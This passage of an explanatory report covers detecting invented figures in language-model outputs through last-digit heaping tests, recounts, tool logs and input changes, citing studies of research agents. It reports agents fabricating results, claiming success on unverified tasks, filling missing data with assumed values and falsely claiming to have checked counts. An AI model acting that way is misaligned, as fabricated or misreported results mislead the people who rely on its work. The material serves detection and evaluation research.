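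The number of decimal places alone may account for much of this result, which at first sight is the best for digits in the literature on language models. The genuine tables averaged 1.59 decimal places and GPT-4o's averaged 0.99, so a classifier could do fairly well without looking at which digits appear. The results don't separate the effect of decimal places from the effect of the digits themselves.

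Table layout did even better, even though it has nothing to do with whether anyone ran an experiment. All the invented papers came from one procedure with a fixed template, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise that procedure. The feature that Huang and colleagues consider most important, the mismatch between numbers and headings, measures how improbable the digits are under another language model compared with the surrounding text. The version shown here uses the old model GPT-2 and, on its own, does little better than guessing. With a newer model, the feature reached 79.4%.

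The detector also performed poorly on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. The full version caught only 21.8% of the inventions while flagging 5.4% of genuine papers. Huang and colleagues give no separate figure for the digit features on these papers, so it is unclear whether those features worked any better than the others.

Some of the differences found between GPT-4o's tables and genuine ones can be detected without a theory of digits. In GPT-4o's tables, the most common value made up 19.9% of the numbers on average, compared with 11.3% in genuine tables. About 42% of the columns in GPT-4o's tables rose or fell without interruption, compared with 19% in genuine ones. Rows in genuine tables were also about twice as likely to contain a number equal to the difference between two others, as happens when researchers print an old score, a new score and the improvement. If a model invents all three,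 the improvement may not equal the difference between the scores.

Huang and colleagues also ran the full detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading conference on language technology, and it flagged 17. They had set the threshold to flag about 5% of honest papers, which would mean about 73 false alarms if all the papers were honest. The 17 flags are therefore no evidence that any of the papers contained invented tables, and the researchers treat the flagged papers only as a list for manual review.

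### How often do reports contain invented statistics?

The published rates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. They studied *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed its integrity check.

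The results are much less dramatic when numbers are counted individually. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining numbers to the right result and 47 to the wrong one, and found no source for six. They had deliberately favoured numbers that an automatic checker had already traced when choosing the sample, so the share of bad numbers in the papers as a whole was probably higher.

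In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had Claude models revise papers based on ten real research projects, with another model acting as reviewer. The 40 finished drafts contained 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed. Two models independently checked a random sample of 300 of these against the raw data and agreed that 13 were wrong, or about 4%. Among the 206 numbers that both classed as either right or wrong, the rate was about 6%.

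Even when few numbers are wrong, a large share of papers can contain an error. The drafts had about 30 new or changed numbers each. If 4% of such numbers are wrong, independently of one another, a draft has a 71% chance of containing at least one error. The integrity check in *Into the Unknown* is also strict, because a submission has to pass every criterion that counts. The result also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another model regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed six.

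Neither study tallied the digits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left out whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years, but a last-digit test needs counts. Two of the false claims they quote involve round counts. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. But the agents may have copied the 400 and the ten from their plans, and two examples are too few to establish heaping.

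A digit test would probably have missed the errors that Nguyen and Bagci found. One agent printed a change of −3.05% as −3.0%. Another had 48 successes out of 200 and reported an effect of 48 percentage points instead of 24, and a third counted 14 data series where there were 12. These errors in rounding, units and definitions leave last digits that look ordinary. Even if 4% of the 300 numbers had been invented and all of those had ended in 0 or 5, the expected number with such endings would rise only from 60 to about 70, short of the 74 needed for significance at the 5% level.

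Recalculating each number worked far better. Nguyen and Bagci had agents attach to every figure a short program that recalculated it from the raw data. This caught 12 of the 13 errors, while searching the project's files for matching values caught one. The two checks wrongly flagged similar numbers of correct figures (24 and 22 out of 193). The main weakness of recalculation is that the program may calculate the wrong quantity, as happened with the 14 series.

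Language models that review papers are a poor substitute. When Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in a paper, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An agent that revises a paper to raise its review score therefore has little incentive to correct the numbers.

Reports based on web pages and documents need a different check, because there may be no raw data to recalculate from. *Nomad* (2026) proposes a measure called numeric groundedness, aimed at made-up dollar amounts, years and percentages. It uses fixed rules to check whether the sources cited near a number support it. Limiting the search to nearby citations is sensible, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a looser test, which accepts a number if it appears anywhere in an agent's files, let through 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

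### Measurements that never took place

Agents sometimes report work they did not do. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a test called EviBound, in which an agent working from a prompt alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none had been verified as complete. Digit tests cannot check a claim like that because it contains no digits to test. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) studied three agents across 13 fields of computer science and reports that they fabricated results and generally failed to carry out experiments and describe them faithfully.

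*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which the model MiniMax M3 was combining the results of several feeding experiments. When the agent tried to read one source, the reply was that the figures were inside images and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then wrote a program that filled in the missing averages from fragments of text and an assumed weight gain of about 2,800 grams. From these it calculated that the highest dose had a significant negative effect, with an effect size of −2.55 and a *p*-value of 0.047.

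The paper describes such inventions as rare and this one as a borderline case, since the agent used some real values and labelled the step a "reconstruction". The case still shows how digit tests can miss an invented number. The assumed weight of 2,800 is round, but it is visible only in the program. A reader testing the finished report would be checking the published effect size and *p*-value, which are not round because the program calculated them, using sound arithmetic.

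## How would one test a model's outputs, and what would a flag mean?

No published study seems to have applied Whipple's or Myers' index to a language model's output, but demographers, fraud investigators and people who test models have worked out most of the steps. These steps are easiest to combine for whole numbers that a model presents as counts, like the figure the shop manager wanted.

### Choosing the numbers

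The analyst should decide which numbers to test before looking at their digits. A suitable class might be the number of delivery complaints a model reports for each of several hundred shops. The test should exclude years, prices, percentages and order numbers because they have digit patterns of their own.

Confidence ratings would especially distort the result, because models almost always give them in multiples of five. Adding 20 such ratings to a batch of 200 genuine counts would raise Whipple's index from 100 to about 133.

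The test should also exclude copied figures, because their digits reflect the source and not the model. A program can search the source for each reported number, but small numbers, especially round ones, often appear there by coincidence. A loose search would therefore exclude many invented 50s and 100s, which the test is meant to detect.

Matching the surrounding words as well is safer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that scores how well a claim's context points to one particular result and compares the claim with nearby wrong values. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. However, it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and the annotators could also trace most of the others, so removing the certified numbers from a batch would still leave many copied figures.

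Automatic extraction also introduces errors. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a research system that links each number it writes to a line in its experiment log. A checker extracted 639 numbers from 15 of the system's papers and matched 627 of them. Most of the 12 unmatched numbers were not results; one example is the 80 in "80GB GPU". Hardware sizes and settings are often round, so a digit test that included them could falsely report heaping.

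The analyst should also remove labelled estimates, using a list of words such as "about" and "roughly" drawn up in advance. The analyst also needs a rule for missing answers. Dai and Fan asked for a single integer, but 3,887 of 45,287 replies did not follow that format, and more than half of those were blank. These failures were concentrated beyond the models' counting limits, so discarding them without reporting them would make a model look more reliable than it is.

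### Building a baseline

The analyst can learn what last digits to expect from correct counts by giving the model files whose true counts are already known. The analyst can build these files from complaints that people have labelled, choosing how many delivery complaints go in each. Using every number from 103 to 502 equally often, or from 13 to 112 for shorter files, gives each last digit the same share, as Shao and colleagues did in their arithmetic test. The length of the files should vary independently of the count, so that the model can't estimate the count from the length.

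It helps to run this set twice, once with a program counting the labels and once with no tools. If the index is 130 when a program does the counting, the model is rounding exact results, so an index of 130 on the real files would not be evidence of guessing. The run without tools shows which numbers the model tends to output when it miscounts.

The true counts in the real files may not be evenly spread. Counting by hand in a random sample of those files would show whether the baseline fits them.

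Each count should come from a separate conversation. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out that five estimates written in one reply depend on one another. A model may repeat a favourite digit within a reply or avoid one it has just used, and either way the batch contains less information than its size suggests.

### Setting the thresholds

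The test should be two-sided, because models write too many round numbers in some tasks and too few in others. With 200 real counts, Whipple's index falls outside the range from 72 to 128 about 5% of the time, so a value outside that range would be a flag. Myers' index or a chi-square test can then check for preferences among the other digits.

Existing software can do this after a small adjustment. Templ, in *Whipple Index (Original and Modified)*, documents a function for the statistical language R that calculates the index from a list of ages. It ignores anything below 23 or above 62, which would discard most counts. Moving each count into that range by a multiple of 40 solves the problem without changing its last digit:

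adjusted count = 23 + remainder of (count − 23) ÷ 40

For example, 347 becomes 27 and 502 becomes 62.

An analyst who tests five models with two indices runs ten tests. If the tests were independent and all the numbers genuine, at least one test would still be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this. The analyst ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. With *p*-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the 0.004 result remains significant, although three of the four would have been significant on their own.

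All these choices should be public before the data come in. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* published its hypotheses, the direction of each test, the smallest effects of interest, the rules for missing data and the lists of tests for Holm's method before formal collection began.

### A batch with one invented figure in ten

Suppose a model invents 10% of its figures, 90% of the invented ones end in 0 or 5, and 20% of the honest ones do. The share of round figures in the batch is

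0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27

so Whipple's index is 135. The number of figures needed to detect this excess is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.842 × √(0.27 × 0.73)) ÷ (0.27 − 0.20)]² ≈ 217

Here 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the excess (80% *power*). The analyst would expect 44 round figures out of 220 if all were genuine, and about 59 in this mixture.

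Stricter tests and rarer inventions require more data:

| Test, with 80% power | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| One-sided at 5%, 10% invented | about 220 |
| Two-sided at 5%, 10% invented | about 275 |
| Two-sided at 0.5% (the strictest step of Holm's method for ten tests), 10% invented | about 460 |
| One-sided at 5%, 5% invented | about 840 |

These numbers hold only if the figures are independent. If each reply contains five figures, and roundness has a correlation of 0.2 between figures in the same reply, the sample has to be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, or about 400 figures instead of 220.

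Even a clear flag is only weak evidence about any one figure. Of every 100 figures in the mixture, nine are invented and round, and 18 are genuine and round. A round reply such as "50" therefore has only a one in three chance of being invented, and a figure that isn't round has a chance of about one in 73.

The flag is more useful for choosing which figures to recount. Recounting the 59 round figures would find about 20 of the 22 invented ones, whereas recounting 59 figures chosen at random would find about six. The analyst should still recount some figures that aren't round, in case the model's invented figures are less round than expected.

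*Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection* describes a pilot study that used last digits as this sort of screen. The study covered test centres that had billed for tests on at least 30 days, and it flagged the 10% with the largest chi-square statistics for last digits. Health authorities then investigated previously unsuspected centres that the statistical methods had flagged. Unusual test volumes could have innocent explanations, such as opening hours or the number of staff.

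A follow-up investigation is the right response to a flag, but the 10% rule is a poor one to copy because it would flag a tenth of the centres even if all of them were honest. Thirty days of data also give an expected count of only three per digit, below the usual minimum of five.

### Why the invented share remains unknown

The calculation above starts from the share of invented figures, but an analyst sees only the share of round ones. If *r* is that share and *q* is the share of inventions that are round, then

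invented share = (*r* − 0.20) ÷ (*q* − 0.20)

The same index of 135 is compatible with very different answers:

| Inventions ending in 0 or 5 | Implied share of figures invented | Chance that a round figure is invented |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 32% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 23% | 43% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% |
| 27% | 100% | 100% |

If 20% of the invented figures end in 0 or 5, as ordinary exact counts do, Whipple's index stays at 100 however many figures the model invents. If the index is 135 and exactly 20% of ordinary exact counts end in 0 or 5, at least 8.75% of the figures must be something other than ordinary exact counts, though these may include legitimately rounded figures.

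Looking at all ten digits does not remove the problem, because the analyst has nine independent shares but ten unknowns (the invented share and nine digit shares among the inventions). Sampling error widens the range further. With 220 figures, the 95% margin on a round share of 27% is about six percentage points, so even an analyst who knew that 90% of inventions were round could only place the invented share between about 2% and 18%.

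Demographers' procedures for correcting heaped ages would not recover the true counts from a model's outputs. Rasul, Nasir and Jdanov (2024), in *New adjustment procedure for distortion in age distribution*, move people from over-reported last digits to the nearest under-reported ones until each digit has a tenth of the total. They conclude from Whipple's index that the adjusted data are perfectly accurate, but the index measures the evenness that the procedure imposes, so this result is close to automatic. Moving people to a nearby digit makes sense if someone who reports 45 is really 44 or 46, but a model that miscounts may write 50 when the answer is 83, an error too large for this procedure to correct.

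### False alarms

A model can report every count correctly and still fail a heaping test, because many real numbers are round by choice. A campaign may stop collecting signatures at 500, a pollster may stop after 1,000 interviews, and a course may cap enrollment at 30.

Prices are a well-documented example. Bloomfield, Chin and Craig (2024), in *The Allure of Round Number Prices for Individual Investors*, analysed about 134 million US stock trades. Whole-dollar prices made up 3.73%, compared with the 1% expected with uniform endings, and all prices ending in 0 or 5 cents made up 21.34%, compared with 20%. The index is only 106.7, but an excess of that size would be significant at the 5% level in a batch of about 3,400 accurately copied prices. A tally of the last two digits would show that the other endings in 0 or 5, taken together, were slightly rarer than expected.

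Source data that people have already rounded can also cause a false flag, even if the analyst filters out copied figures. If a model adds up ages from a survey in which people rounded to the nearest five, its totals will end in 0 or 5 even though it computed them. The analyst should calculate the same totals with a program and compare them with the model's.

A batch of only correct answers can also heap. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* reports that older models were often more accurate at counting words when the answer was a multiple of ten. Suppose the true counts are evenly spread and a model is right 90% of the time at multiples of ten but 50% of the time elsewhere. Its correct answers would have a Whipple's index of about 130. Some of them may be lucky guesses, but the user would be wrong to reject them as inaccurate.

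The wrong test can also create a false alarm. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* re-examines a claim that the last digits of statistics in *Nature* were uneven. That claim contributed to a review of statistical practice at *Nature Medicine*. It was based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gave significant scores of 2.7 for 610 test statistics and 1.4 for 181 *p*-values. But that test is for continuous quantities, and a digit can take only ten values. Valid tests found no significant unevenness.

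The wrong test can make evenly distributed digits look uneven. If the software compares digits with a continuous spread from 0 to 9, a perfectly equal mix of digits produces a gap of 0.1, because a tenth of them are 0 and the continuous spread has nothing at or below 0. The score is the gap multiplied by the square root of the sample size, so this gap alone gives 2.5 for 610 numbers and 1.3 for 181. The test itself could therefore have produced nearly all of the apparent unevenness.

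### What the test misses

A digit test misses some invented numbers that look irregular. It also misses errors that leave the overall spread of digits unchanged, such as the Gemini 3.7 Flash answers that were exactly 100 too low. Similarly, if a model overlooks the final complaint in every file, all its counts are one too low, but last digits that were evenly spread stay evenly spread. Among the 697 failed reasoning attempts that Dai and Fan classified, 95 were real counts in which the model got the size of the last group wrong. In another 56, the model used a valid rule, such as adding one to the number of commas, but had never measured the number it put into the rule.

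Real figures given the wrong meaning are even harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues found that when AI agents reported the holdings of groups of investment firms, about 91% of their claims had digits and arithmetic that matched the source, but fewer than half referred to the right thing. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's current debt as 4,892, a number with nothing suspicious in its digits. The correct figure was 4,955, and 4,892 was only the long-term debt due within a year.

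### Recounting and checking the log

A recount can show whether a single figure is correct. It can also take less work than a digit test when checking a whole batch. If a tenth of the figures are invented and all of those are wrong, recounting 30 figures at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The digit test needs about 220 figures for an 80% chance of detecting that some are invented, and it doesn't measure how far off any of them are. A recount also finds ordinary mistakes, so a mismatch does not show that the model invented the figure. Digit tests make most sense when the original files are unavailable or each recount takes hours.

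Whoever recounts should not know the model's answer. Asking the same model to check its own figure is a poor substitute for an independent recount. In 57 of the failed attempts, the model gave a candidate answer before counting anything, then produced checks that agreed with it. Another model gave the wrong count for a list of 37 items and wrote "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", although its visible reasoning contained no counting.

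A tool log is better evidence than such a statement. The analyst should look for a call that opened the right file, counted the right thing and returned the figure in the reply. Counts should match exactly. The checker for *ScientistOne* accepts differences of up to 5%, which is reasonable for many measurements but would let a reported count of 50 pass when the log contains 48.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes checking every number when it is displayed. The software marks a number as verified only if it is tied to an authoritative source and passes fixed rules. This is a sensible default, but a number without a mark is not necessarily false. Similarly, a missing tool call does not prove that a model guessed, because models can count short lists correctly without tools. The link to the source also has to capture what the number refers to. Otherwise, a figure of 4,892 that refers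 to something else could pass as ExxonMobil's current debt.

### Changing the input

If the analyst adds one delivery complaint to a file, a model that is counting should give an answer one higher. The two versions should be run in separate conversations, because if the earlier answer were in the same conversation, the model could add one to it without recounting. The analyst should also try adding a complaint about something else, such as price. If that also raises the answer, the model may be estimating from the length of the file.

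One pair of answers proves little, because answers can differ even when the input is the same. When Dai and Fan sent the same list to a reseller's service eight times at temperature zero, they got two different answers. Adding more items to the list at once makes the test more informative. Suppose the list contains 48 delivery complaints and the model reports 50. Adding 20 more brings the true count to 68, so a model that counts and rounds should report 70, but one that favours 50 may report 50 again.

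The checks respond differently to the main kinds of error:

| How the model got its figure | Digit test on a batch | Recount | Adding 20 items | Asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed a favourite round number | Can detect it | Detects it unless the guess is right | Answer may not move | Answers may agree |
| Guessed a favourite irregular number | May detect it | Detects it unless the guess is right | Answer may not move | Answers may agree |
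| Counted correctly, then rounded | May raise an alarm | Finds a small difference | Answer rises by about 20 | Answers usually agree |
| Counted, but 100 short every time | Misses it | Detects it | Answer rises by 20 | Answers agree |
| Copied a figure from the wrong row | Misses it | Detects it | Answer does not move | Answers may agree |

### Why repeated answers are weak evidence

When you ask a model the same question several times, disagreement among the answers is much more informative than agreement. If the model answers 41, 47 and 52, at least two of the answers are wrong. Many people trust an answer that keeps coming back, but a strong preference for one number also produces agreement, as with the small Gemma model in Ansari's study that almost always answers 17.

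Weaker preferences can mislead too. Coronado-Blázquez found that GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 each chose 7 in about 80% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. At that rate, five requests would all return 7 about a third of the time, and 7 would win a majority vote among the five answers 94% of the time.

The problem extends to questions with right answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's wrong answers to trivia and science questions and asked the model each question 15 more times. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 replies meant the same as the original wrong answer. A detector based on disagreement rated a self-consistent error as more suspicious than a right answer only 36% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For errors that varied between replies, the figure was 82% to 92%.

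That gap is partly built into the definition, since self-consistent errors are selected for showing no disagreement, and a method that looks for disagreement can't find them. Two other results are more informative. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. Detectors that use the model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors.

Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. These models are old, and the questions did not involve counting. Agreement between models may be less reassuring for numbers, because different models overproduce some of the same ones, such as 7 in the range 1 to 10.

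### A validation on public counting records

Researchers could test the whole procedure on existing data. Dai and Fan have published the raw logs of their counting experiment, including the true count for every list. Each scan lengthens the list one item at a time, so researchers can compare neighbouring replies to see whether the answer rises when the list gains an item.

The logs record whether each answer was right, but not whether the model computed it. Researchers would need to label each answer as computed or not without using its last digit, or the validation would be circular. They could compare the answers for five consecutive lengths at a time. If the answers rise by about one at each step, the model is tracking the length, even if every answer is three too low. If the answers stay at one value or jump around, it probably isn't. Some labels will be wrong, so researchers should check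 that the results don't depend on the exact labeling rule.

Running the digit tests on batches of answers for which the model did keep track of the count would show how often the tests raise false alarms. The scans contain more short lists than long ones because they all start at one and stop at different lengths. The right baseline is therefore the true counts for the same questions, not an equal 10% share for each digit.

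Answers produced without keeping track would show what share of guesses end in 0 or 5, which the mixture calculation needs. Researchers could then mix them with tracked answers in known proportions and see how often a batch of 220 is flagged. The 90% share assumed earlier may be too high. The failed reasoning attempts suggest that about 40% of all wrong answers end in 0 or 5, though that figure includes miscounts as well as guesses. If 40% of guesses ended in 0 or 5, a batch containing 10% guesses would have an index of only 110, and the one-sided test would flag it about one time in five.

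The existing logs contain too few guesses to measure this well for each model, because a scan can stop after a handful of wrong answers past the limit. Pooling the models' guesses would hide differences in their preferences. Collecting more answers should be affordable, since testing all the commercial models cost Dai and Fan about $200. Researchers should set thresholds using models from some developers and test those thresholds on models from others, because related models may share preferences.

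Rows of identical letters are also unusual to count. A model that guesses 50 or 100 for them might guess 47 for customer complaints, so the thresholds would need to be tested again on labelled complaints before anyone used them on a shop's files.
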